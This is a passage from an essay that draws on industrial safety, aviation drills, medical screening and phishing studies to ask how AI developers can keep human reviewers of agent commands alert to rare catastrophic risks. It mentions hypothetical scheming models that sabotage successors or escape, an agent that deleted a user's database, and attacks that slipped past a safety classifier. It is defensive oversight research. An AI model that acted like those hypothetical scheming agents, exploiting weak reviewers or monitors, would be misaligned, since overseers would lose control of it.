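Bayona and colleagues (2024) looked for causes that distinguish serious accidents from others. They collected 38 recent incidents from North American construction. In 13 of them someone died, nearly died or suffered a permanent injury, and in another 13 no one needed more than first aid. The other 12 were near misses in which a worker was exposed to enough energy to kill, such as from a moving vehicle or a long drop, but escaped serious harm. Safety experts who did not know how each incident had ended then judged which of seven factors had been present.

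| Factor | Serious or fatal | Near miss | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier that works even if someone makes a mistake | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Work plan missing or not followed | 92% | 75% | 23% |
| Workers had grown comfortable with the hazard | 77% | 75% | 85% |
| Tools, time or other resources lacking | 23% | 17% | 23% |

The top row partly reflects how cases were chosen. The study defined a near miss as an incident without such a barrier, so the figure for near misses had to be 100%, and it selected minor injuries from hazards with little energy, which require little protection. The difference in planning is better evidence. Growing comfortable with a hazard, which resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA, was about equally common in serious and minor accidents. It may therefore be a shared cause, but with only 13 cases in each group, the study could have missed a sizable difference.

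The paper also describes a 2015 study by Bellamy, who compared fatal and nonfatal accidents involving the same type of hazard. All the causes of the fatal accidents also appeared in the nonfatal ones, though in different proportions. Ventilation had failed in 36% of fatal explosions, for example, and 13% of nonfatal ones. This reconciles much of the evidence. A company can learn a lot about large explosions from a small one, and about falls from a roof from a fall off a low ladder, but it can't learn much about one type of hazard from accidents involving the other.

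Recent evidence gives more support to the idea of a common safety culture. In *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) studied 31 utilities and construction companies. Companies with fewer injuries in the previous 18 months held better safety briefings before each job and had barriers against more of the hazards that could kill. Companies with more of these barriers also had fewer serious injuries. The companies volunteered for the study and supplied their own trained assessors. The researchers had calculated that they needed 26 companies, but they probably had fewer after removing unreliable data and outliers.

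This conflicts less with the chemical-plant study than it might seem to. Construction workers mostly die in more severe versions of the accidents that injure them, such as falls and being hit by vehicles, whereas a runaway chemical reaction has no everyday version that causes minor injuries. A well-managed company may also be good at both kinds of safety. An outsider could then learn something about its management from its low injury rate, but lowering that rate further wouldn't necessarily make anything else safer.

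### Is worry a fixed quantity?

Everyday safety work could also make disasters more likely if people can only worry about so much. The psychologist Elke Weber calls this the "finite pool of worry". In one study by Weber and her colleagues, Argentine farmers who had seen a drought forecast worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation hadn't changed.

Weber also described a tendency to stop after one protective action, which she called the single-action bias. In 1997 she reported that farmers in the American Midwest who were concerned about climate change tended to respond in one way, such as changing how they farmed or protecting themselves against price swings, but seldom in several. She suggested that the first action relieves the worry that would have prompted a second. If so, employees who have just finished their annual safety training may be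 less likely to take further precautions. But a first precaution also lowers the risk, which makes a second less useful. A farmer who has irrigated the fields, for example, has good reason to buy less drought insurance.

The pandemic let researchers test the finite pool of worry on a large scale. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that COVID-19 had displaced concern about the climate, as it should have if worry were finite, and respondents rated climate change as the bigger threat. In 2023, a team that included Weber herself reported that people who worried more about COVID-19 tended to worry more about other dangers too. Attention did seem to be limited, since people talked less about climate change while they were talking about the virus.

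Tests of the single-action bias have also had mixed results. A 2019 meta-analysis by Alexander Maki and colleagues pooled experiments that encouraged people to do one thing for the environment and then measured whether they did another. People said they intended to do slightly more, but their behavior hardly changed in either direction. This is weak evidence against a strong bias, and it comes from studies of recycling and saving energy, which differ from workplace safety in many ways.

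The difference between worry and attention matters for safety work. After a week of handling spam complaints, an engineer can be as afraid of an engineered pandemic as before, yet have spent no time that week on pandemics.

### Headlines about extinction

In AI, people usually ask the reverse question, whether talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

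The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People thought AI was more likely to cause these harms than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop of the kind the distraction hypothesis predicts. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. The drop didn't appear in the third experiment, which was larger, so it was probably a fluke.

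The experiments used a few headlines, which can't reproduce years of news coverage, and measured opinions, not how people spend time or money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and argues that people should generally presume such claims of distraction false. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes a more careful approach, breaking the claim into steps and finding gaps between them. For example, a rise in investment and hype need not draw attention away from present harms, and the release of ChatGPT may explain both the hype and the talk of extinction.

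For safety work inside a company, the more relevant worry is that small harms distract from large ones. Dealing with everyday misuse can take time from work on catastrophic risks, but there is little reason to expect people to stop caring about those risks, because concern about one danger doesn't generally seem to reduce concern about another.

### When an AI developer's daily work is protective

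Most of AI developers' everyday safety work deals with ordinary misuse and errors. They block scams, correct false answers, and stop agents from deleting the wrong files. The evidence from industry gives them reason to ask, for each of these problems, whether the same failure could cause a catastrophe.

Attention to everyday safety clearly could protect against disasters sometimes. Alexey Grigorev lost his database because his agent was able to destroy it and no safeguard outside the agent's control prevented that. A model working against its developer would exploit the same kind of access, so limiting what agents can delete helps against both accidents and sabotage. Filters are another likely example. A trick that gets a model to write a phishing email may also get it to explain how to culture a pathogen, at least if the two filters work in the same way, and fixing the first filter may then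 fix the second.

But a hostile user or a scheming model, unlike a corroded pipe, might look for the weakest safeguard, so a barrier that stops every honest mistake could still fail against either.

In other cases, everyday problems and disasters have no shared cause, and reducing the everyday problems may even increase the danger. A developer that reduces its model's errors in chemistry makes the model more useful to students and also to someone trying to make a nerve agent. The developer could not detect that danger by counting wrong answers, just as BP could not judge the pressure in its equipment from its injury rate.

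Small harms might also contribute to large ones directly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse. If so, work on present harms would reduce the risk of catastrophe even if the two had no technical failure in common. This position paper proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so it gives no basis for estimating how much protection to expect.

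Whether preventing everyday incidents lowers catastrophic risk depends on how much of that risk has the same causes, and on how much the rest grows if staff are moved off it. Suppose a fifth of a developer's catastrophic risk comes from failures that also cause everyday incidents. Halving those failures would cut the total risk by 10%. But if the developer did this by taking staff off the other four-fifths of the risk, and that part grew by an eighth as a result, the total would not change (0.1 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1), even though everyday incidents had visibly fallen by half. Nobody knows the real proportions for any AI company, and they surely differ between, say, a model that helps make weapons and one that sabotages its successor.

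Everyday harms are worth preventing for their own sake, since most people hurt by AI today are hurt by scams, errors and abuse. A bad everyday record is also more informative about the risk of disaster than a good one. A company that can't keep its agents from accidentally deleting databases probably couldn't contain an agent that was trying to escape.

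## When does frequent practice build vigilance?

Preventing sprained ankles does little to prepare refinery workers for an explosion, but they can also practice for one. Some organizations that handle deadly hazards every day rehearse constantly and very rarely have disasters, so they are the best place to look for evidence that repetition builds vigilance.

### Organizations that rarely fail

Before jets launch from an American aircraft carrier, sailors walk the length of the flight deck side by side, looking for loose bolts and other debris. This safety ritual is easy, scripted and repeated every flying day. But unlike someone answering approval prompts, the sailors regularly find what they are looking for, and they all know that a loose bolt can wreck a jet engine.

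In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant as "high-reliability organizations", which run hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than one would expect. *Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) credits such organizations with five habits. These organizations treat small failures as signs of bigger trouble, distrust simple explanations, keep track of front-line operations, prepare to recover from errors as well as prevent them, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide, regardless of rank.

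One of their examples is a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who lost a tool on the deck and reported it. The ship sent every plane in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the seaman's superiors commended him at a formal ceremony for reporting the loss, even though the response had been very expensive.

Weick and his colleagues argued that these organizations were reliable because people looked for trouble and made sense of it in a consistent way, even though their actions had to vary with the situation. If so, frequent practice helps when people are practicing how to notice and interpret things, and much less when they are only practicing a response.

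One objection is that researchers chose these organizations because they had succeeded, just as Vaughan chose the shuttle's boosters because they had failed. A visitor to NASA in 1985, the year before the Challenger disaster, might well have thought it had several of the five habits.

A good safety record can also owe a lot to luck. American nuclear weapons had never detonated by accident, but in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found many close calls in their history. Safety measures caused some of them. In October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar station in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile heading for Florida. A satellite had come over the horizon while a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba was running.

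Sagan's findings fit the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that failure is normal in some complex systems, whatever their culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* adopts Perrow's view but still recommends habits much like Weick's, including rewards for "curmudgeons", people who criticize everything. It dismisses much of the auditing and documentation in AI as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". Weick's five habits are not much better validated, since nobody can run a randomized trial of them on the Navy's carriers.

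### Submarines after the Thresher

The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, offers better evidence because we can compare its record with the Navy's record before it. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. The last was the Thresher, which sank during a deep-diving test in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst and that the submarine then couldn't blow enough water out of its tanks to surface. The shipyard's records were too poor to show whether workers had made the joints properly.

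The Navy set up SUBSAFE within months, with the narrow purpose of keeping water out of the submarine and getting it back to the surface if water gets in. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes the program in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). For every part it covers, staff must keep "objective quality evidence", such as a measurement or test result that someone else can verify. A signed statement that a weld is sound isn't enough. Auditors check this evidence for each submarine before it goes to sea, and other audits regularly examine how the shipyards work. The managers responsible for cost and schedule can't waive a technical requirement unless separate engineering and safety authorities agree.

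Staff also take SUBSAFE training every year. It covers past failures, above all the loss of the Thresher, and warns against ignorance, arrogance and complacency. Leveson describes it as deliberately emotional. People tend to underweight rare events when their own experience has been uneventful, and most of the staff have never experienced a disaster at sea. Giving them a vivid description of one is a sensible way to counter that tendency.

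In the six decades after the Thresher sank, the Navy lost one more submarine, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and had not received SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20. Under the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the risk of losing a certified submarine is about 5% a year, compared with 33% a year before the program. The shuttle's 24 safe flights were too few to prove much, but the submarine record is long enough to show that the danger fell.

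We can't tell from this how much of the fall in losses was due to SUBSAFE. The submarines of 1915 were primitive, and better designs would have saved lives anyway. The Soviet and Russian navies lost at least four nuclear submarines at sea after 1963, so modern designs alone didn't end such losses. But those four sank after a fire or an explosion on board, which SUBSAFE doesn't directly address, so the American Navy must also have been more careful, or luckier, in other ways.

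Two accidents show the program's value and its limits. In 2005, the San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the inner hull held and the submarine surfaced. In 2001, the Greeneville was demonstrating an emergency ascent to civilian guests when it came up under a Japanese fishing training ship and killed nine people. The emergency surfacing equipment worked, but the crew had failed to make sure nothing was above them.

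Leveson's account doesn't let us separate the effect of the annual training from that of the audits and physical standards. The training may keep people willing to put up with the tedious audits. Copying only the training, which is the cheapest part, would be a mistake.

### When the emergency looks different

Airline pilots regularly practice emergencies in a simulator. To test what this practice teaches, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams (2013) put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies such as an engine failure during takeoff. All 18 responded correctly when an emergency unfolded as it did in training. But they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergency came in an unfamiliar form, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Geven's explanation was that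 ordinary drills leave out the step of recognizing the emergency, because pilots already know what is coming.

The drills may still have been useful. The study had no untrained pilots for comparison, and they might have done much worse in both versions. The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder for anyone. But the result does show that a perfect score in a predictable drill is weak evidence of how someone will do in a real emergency.

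A later experiment in a Dutch simulator tested whether variety helps. Twenty airline pilots practiced the same engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type most of them knew little about. Ten knew in advance what would fail and flew near-identical runs one after another. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and they faced the failures in mixed order, at different moments, and in changing winds.

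All the pilots then flew a surprise test in which an engine lost power and the rudder later malfunctioned. To land safely, they had to adapt what they had practiced.

| | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The varied group had taken longer to identify the rudder failures during part of the practice, so an instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly the sessions went would have picked the wrong one.

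Varied practice did not make the pilots more alert in general. In another surprise test, the speed indicator gave false readings, a fault neither group had practiced. Both groups took about two minutes to work out what was wrong, with no significant difference between them. The varied group had learned how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust. This suggests that rehearsing some emergencies does not keep people ready for all of them, though ten pilots per group is too few to rule out a modest general benefit. The tests came right after the practice, so it is unknown how long the advantage lasts.

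Changing the appearance of security warnings helped people keep noticing them, whereas varying the details from run to run made these pilots work out what the failures had in common.

### Drills in the delivery room

Maternity wards can show whether drills save anyone, which simulators can't. In about one in 150 births, the baby's head comes out but a shoulder gets stuck behind the mother's pelvic bone. Staff have a few minutes to free the shoulder, and pulling too hard can permanently damage the nerves of the baby's arm. A midwife may go a year or more without seeing a case.

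In 2000, Southmead Hospital in Bristol began training all its maternity staff in birth emergencies every year, with doctors and midwives practicing together on a mannequin. Tim Draycott and colleagues (2008) found that among babies whose shoulders got stuck during birth, the share injured fell from 9.3% (30 of 324) in the years before the training began to 2.3% (6 of 262) in the years after. An earlier study by the same group found that brain injuries from lack of oxygen fell from about 27 to 14 per 10,000 births.

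These are large benefits from a yearly drill for a rare emergency. But the hospital had no control group, and the people who ran the training believed in it. Randomized trials elsewhere have been less encouraging. Annemarie Fransen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 12 of 24 Dutch maternity units to a single day of team training in a simulation center and followed nearly 29,000 births. Overall, serious complications were equally common in both groups. Injuries from a stuck shoulder were about half as common in the trained units, though the confidence interval only just excluded no effect. In a 2020 trial, 12 Scottish maternity units started training based on the Bristol course in random order. The training had no clear effect on how many full-term babies were in poor condition five minutes after birth.

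The surgical checklist also produced striking results when enthusiasts used it and weak ones when others adopted it. The results for stuck shoulders are the most consistent, probably because freeing a shoulder takes a specific sequence of movements that people can learn through physical practice and then forget. The Dutch teams also trained once, while staff in Bristol trained every year. That could explain part of the difference in results, but no trial has compared how yearly drills and a single drill affect the number of injured babies.

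### Small penalties, often

Drills prepare people for an emergency, but much of safety is taking dull precautions on days when nothing happens. In a 2007 paper, the psychologists Dov Zohar and Ido Erev argued that workers skip these precautions because they learn from what usually happens. Working without earplugs is more comfortable every day, and the harm comes later or not at all. Threatening severe punishment doesn't help much if it is rarely carried out, because people underweight rare punishments just as they do rare accidents. Zohar and Erev therefore favored frequent, mild consequences.

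A simple example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that skipping a precaution is worth 1 point to a worker. One inspector catches 1% of the skips and fines the worker 200 points, while another catches half of them and fines the worker 4. On average, both take 2 points per skip, so skipping is a bad deal under either. But suppose the worker judges by the last ten skips:

- Under the harsh inspector, the chance of no fine in ten skips is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%, so skipping usually looks profitable.
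- Under the mild inspector, skipping looks unprofitable if at least three of the ten led to a fine (3 × 4 = 12, which is more than the 10 points gained). The chance of that is about 95%.

The mild inspector therefore deters this worker about 95% of the time and the harsh one about 10%, with the same average penalty. But the mild inspector has to detect 50 times as many skips.

Field evidence supports the general idea, though it involved attention from supervisors instead of fines. In a 2002 experiment, Zohar gave supervisors at a maintenance center weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. They began to do so more often, while supervisors in the control groups didn't change. Minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs.

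This method works best on behavior that a supervisor can see. A supervisor can see whether a worker is wearing earplugs, but can't tell whether an engineer read a command before approving it unless the company plants test cases. The consequences of a poor result also have to stay mild, as the cheating by missile officers at Malmstrom showed.

### A fake phishing email every month

Phishing tests seem to combine frequent practice with mild consequences. A company sends its employees fake versions of the emails criminals use to steal passwords. Anyone who clicks a link in one lands on a page that explains the mistake. The tests are cheap and arrive while people are doing other work, as a real attack would.

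Simulated phishing exercises have worked poorly in the two largest field studies. In one, Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun (2022) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. Employees who got a training page after clicking in a simulated phishing email did not become harder to fool, and if anything became easier to fool. In a questionnaire, many said the page made them feel safe or that the company was protecting them, so false reassurance is a plausible explanation.

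Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Recently completing the yearly security course made no measurable difference to whether people clicked. The training pages shown after a click reduced clicking by less than two percentage points. Three quarters of the time, people spent a minute or less on the page. Those who finished an interactive version clicked less afterward, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

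The content of the email mattered far more than the training. About 2% of recipients clicked a link to update their email password, while 31% clicked one about a change to the vacation policy. Staff apparently recognized the standard phishing email and missed the unfamiliar one, much like the 747 pilots. Varying the fake emails didn't fix this, perhaps because employees who ignore a fake email usually get no feedback, and those who click get a page that hardly anyone reads. The Dutch pilots, by contrast, got an explanation after their first attempt at each kind of failure and then tried again immediately.

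These studies don't refute Zohar and Erev. Most employees pass most of the tests, so they rarely experience any consequence, and a page they can close in a second is hardly a penalty. Monthly tests may also be too infrequent to offset the hundreds of harmless emails in between.

Two other results are more hopeful. The company in the first study also gave employees a button to report suspicious emails, and they kept using it for the whole 15 months with no sign of fatigue. Together, they spotted new phishing campaigns quickly, so the company could benefit from a few alert people even if the rest weren't paying attention. In a 2024 follow-up, Lain and his colleagues found that phishing tests can help a little, because they remind people of the threat rather than because of what the training page teaches. Most people who clicked already knew what phishing was but weren't thinking about it at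 the time. This supports part of the hopeful hypothesis, since regular reminders can restore attention, at least to a danger as common as phishing.

### Rehearsing an AI catastrophe

An AI developer that wants to practice for its worst case has few examples to follow. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have worked extensively on how to prevent a loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control, but very little on how to respond to one. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers write clear rules for escalating an incident and test them in regular exercises. They also point out that nobody has set a clear threshold for treating such an incident as an emergency.

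Written guidance covers incident reporting in more detail than rehearsal. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on European and Californian rules, names an executive to manage the response to serious incidents and sets deadlines for reporting them to the authorities. The developer has 24 hours if people are in imminent danger and 15 days if a model has deceived the company to get around its controls. The section on incident readiness doesn't include drills. METR says the document isn't its own recommendation, so the omission mostly reflects what regulators ask for.

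Security is a partial exception. An earlier document from METR suggested frequent exercises simulating sophisticated attacks on the company. According to METR's comparison of company policies, Microsoft promises such exercises for its high-risk models. These exercises test whether an intruder could steal a model, which is a different problem from a model working against the company from the inside.

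China has gone further in treating AI as a possible source of emergencies. Its national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Guidelines from September 2025 call for generative AI providers to prepare for emergencies and to assess their own response afterward. Zhang and colleagues focus on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

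Some AI companies rehearse for catastrophes. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow one. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and said it doesn't regard these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

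The planning that Curi describes is mostly about politics. The executives expect a public revolt and want to influence the laws that Congress would then pass, so they are focusing on educating its members now. This suggests that people at these companies still think about catastrophe, and many insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. But preparing for the hearings after a disaster doesn't give anyone practice in preventing one.

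| Exercise | Status | Public results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's discussions of emergency scenarios | Confirmed by the company | None known |
| Executives' planning for a political backlash | Reported by Curi | None known |
| Anthropic's exercises for three kinds of emergency | Pledged in May 2025 | None known |
| Regular loss-of-control exercises at AI developers | Recommended by Somani and colleagues | None known |
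| Crisis exercises for government decision-makers | Run by RAND and its partners | Several published reports |

The exercises with published results are about governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated crisis involving AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise whose participants acted as the US president's top security advisers. An exercise on biological risks in the same series led Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, to propose better early warning of outbreaks and a set of prepared responses. Exercises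 like these are good at revealing what a government lacks. Testing whether participants would handle a real crisis any better would take a second, different crisis and a comparison group, as in the Dutch simulator.

Discussion exercises also tend to start by telling everyone what has gone wrong, so participants don't practice recognizing the problem, which is the step the 747 pilots had trouble with. OpenAI once took hours to stop an agent that a person was already reviewing. It could begin a drill with an ambiguous alert on an ordinary afternoon and time how long staff take to decide that it is serious and shut the agent down.

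## Which designs keep attention on rare catastrophic risks?

Organizations can test people with drills on days set aside for them. They can also insert known dangerous cases into ordinary work, as airports have done for years and AI developers could do with commands and transcripts. Other designs change how much people review, who reviews, or whether a person reviews at all. The evidence for these designs ranges from good to almost nonexistent.

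### Fake guns in real suitcases

Many airports use threat image projection, a system that occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener then learns at once that the threat was fake. The system makes threats seem less rare and gives the airport a score for each screener. At many European airports, a screener whose score falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before going back to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport caught 88% of the fake threats.

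Planted cases can also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two target letters, students found 74% of the rare targets with planted displays and 69% without them.

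But students improved only on what the researchers had planted. When students searched for both T and O but the researchers planted only Ts, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain the result. Similarly, planting a hundred deleted databases may teach reviewers to look for deletions and miss a model editing its successor's training data.

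Planted targets helped even when the students got no feedback on them, so Becker and colleagues think they work mainly by making targets seem more common. This takes many plants. The first experiment used 50 to raise the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. An engineer who answers 200 harmless prompts a day would need about 67 planted targets to reach the same share, which is a third more work. A few plants a week can be used to measure attention but probably won't improve it much.

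*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram. Chen and Howe imitated this with volunteers and artificial images. Either two people read each image, or one person read it and used the time saved to read images with planted targets. The planting was openly announced, and it raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With planted targets, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing sign that they had become better at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but advised against one.

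That result is less discouraging for AI developers than it was for the radiologists. One reader with planted cases did about as well as two without them, and flagging more readily is an improvement if a miss is far worse than a false alarm. However, each experiment included only seven pairs of first readers.

### Practice cases that are half dangerous

Companies that give reviewers feedback have to decide what proportion of the feedback cases should be dangerous. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested two proportions in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using a website where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells. The other third came with immediate feedback and determined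 who won the prizes. Of these, 20% showed cancerous cells for some participants and 50% for others.

Participants who got feedback on a set of images that was 20% cancerous missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. Those whose feedback set was 50% cancerous missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so their two error rates were much closer. Everyone had the same mix of images without feedback, so the difference came from the feedback. This fits Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback after every case makes people more reluctant to report rare targets. They found no such effect when people got a summary after a batch of cases, but all the evidence on summaries came from a single publication.

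Changing the feedback trades one kind of error for another. Epping and colleagues did better by asking some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no. They corrected each person's estimates using the images with known answers, averaged nine people's estimates for each image, and then corrected the average in the same way. If p is an estimate and f is the corrected version, the formula is

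ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β.

The number β moves every estimate up or down, while α makes estimates more or less extreme. If α and β are both 1, an average estimate of 30% becomes 54%, and the image counts as cancerous. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, nine people voting yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The corrected averages missed about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. Correcting the average produced this improvement, but correcting only the individual estimates made misses more common, possibly because each person had judged too few images with known answers.

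A company could do the same with flagged transcripts by having reviewers write down how likely each one is to show sabotage. The company could then set the probability that triggers an investigation, so that the decision doesn't depend on each reviewer's sense of which flags usually turn out to be nothing.

### Why a vote can make things worse

Whether adding reviewers reduces misses depends on how the company combines their answers. Epping and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment where some students judged sets of cells in which only 10% were cancerous. The average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

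A majority vote amplifies whichever answer each person is more likely to give. If seven people each independently have a 51.1% chance of missing a target, the chance that a majority misses it is about 52.4%. With a thousand such people, that chance would be higher.

If any one reviewer's objection could stop a command, seven independent reviewers like these would miss only 0.9% of the dangers (0.511⁷). But if each also objected to 5% of harmless commands, together they would stop 30% of them (1 − 0.95⁷). Real reviewers would also miss more than 0.9% of the dangers, because their errors aren't independent when the rarity of danger makes them all reluctant to report it. Two reviewers who can each stop a command are probably a better use of people than a committee that votes.

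### How reviewers recognize a plant

Planted tests lose much of their value if people can tell which cases are fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport screeners rate 600 planted images, and the screeners judged that 34% looked wrong in some way. For example, the weapon floated at an odd angle, poked through the heel of a shoe, or lay unrealistically on top of a small purse. Flaws were much more common in images of loose items in a tray (65%) than in images of bags (8%). Screeners who notice such flaws may start looking for bad editing instead of weapons.

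Even so, the effect on the scores may be modest. If screeners caught all the odd-looking images, an overall rate of 88% would mean they caught 82% of the rest. Airport screeners did much worse in an undercover operation, missing more than 70% of mock weapons, according to Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. Among other differences between the two tests, a person trying to get a weapon through can choose where to hide it, which the software that adds fake weapons doesn't do.

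AI developers face both problems. An engineer might recognize a planted command because it mentions a server that doesn't exist, and a model that really was working against its developer might do something nobody thought to plant.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors in agents' output and treating a miss as a signal that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the scores to evaluate staff. Reviewers would then have a reason to warn each other about the planted errors, much as the missile officers at Malmstrom shared their answers. A company can reduce this risk by publishing only one score for the whole review process, but then it can't tell which reviewers need help.

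Several other remedies have not eliminated the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Becker and colleagues list experiments that made people wait before answering, showed them which parts of a display they hadn't looked at, or split the display in two.

In one design, people had to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was there, and they missed rare targets no more often than common ones. Airports can't use this design because every bag would produce a suspect item. When another team also asked whether the chosen item was really a target, people again missed rare targets more often. But a team that reads 50 transcripts a week could use the design without that second question. Each week, reviewers would name the three most worrying transcripts, and someone else would investigate all three fully, even if they all looked harmless.

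### What cutting the volume achieves

Anthropic's coding study gives a rough basis for calculating how much it helps to review less. Suppose reviewers catch 17% of dangerous requests among their first 50 and 5% after that. If one dangerous request lands at random among 200, the chance that the reviewer catches it is

(50/200) × 17% + (150/200) × 5% = 8%.

Now suppose a software filter handles most requests and passes only 20 to the reviewer. If it passes on the dangerous one 90% of the time, the chance of catching that request becomes 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%. That is nearly double the earlier chance, but the dangerous request still gets through about 85% of the time. Even a perfect filter would raise the chance of catching it only to 17%.

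| Design | Chance of catching the dangerous request |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, 200 requests | 8% |
| Four reviewers, 50 requests each | 17% |
| One reviewer, 20 requests from the filter | 15% |
| The same 20 requests, with a reviewer who catches 60% | 54% |

The last row uses the refusal rate from Yan's simulated day, when people had nothing else to do and read plain descriptions of what the assistant was asking to do. Reducing the number of prompts raises the catch rate from 8% to 15%, and better reviewing then raises it to 54%. The 60% refusal rate may be too high for real commands, and the 17% rate too low for engineers whose own data is at stake, but the gap is large enough that companies shouldn't rely only on reducing the number of prompts.

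Reviewers also need better information about each request. After Apollo Research found attacks that Anthropic's classifier missed, Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. For example, the classifier now gets information about any unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and it checks whether the destination is public before code leaves the computer. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A person deciding on the same command needs those facts at least as much. If Grigorev's screen had listed the live course platform and its two and a half years of student work, he would have been much more likely to stop.

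Reviewers also need time. A reviewer who must choose between reading a script and delivering a product by evening will often choose the product. Managers can change that by not counting careful review as delay. Mitchell and colleagues recommend doing this by dropping output targets that penalize scrutiny.

Another way to reduce permission requests is to run the agent in a sandbox, where it doesn't need to ask. Unlike a permission prompt, a sandbox protects people who have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic describes this approach as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

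### Fewer, larger decisions

An agent could finish a meaningful piece of work and show the person all the changes together, instead of asking for approval of every command. Mitchell and colleagues expect this to help because people can judge related actions side by side. For example, a hundred small edits may each look fine but together remove every safety check from a program.

The direct evidence for this design is weak, since users often reject plans but may do so for reasons unrelated to danger. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do. A person could approve a sensible-sounding plan to "clean up unused resources" without learning which resources the agent has classified as unused.

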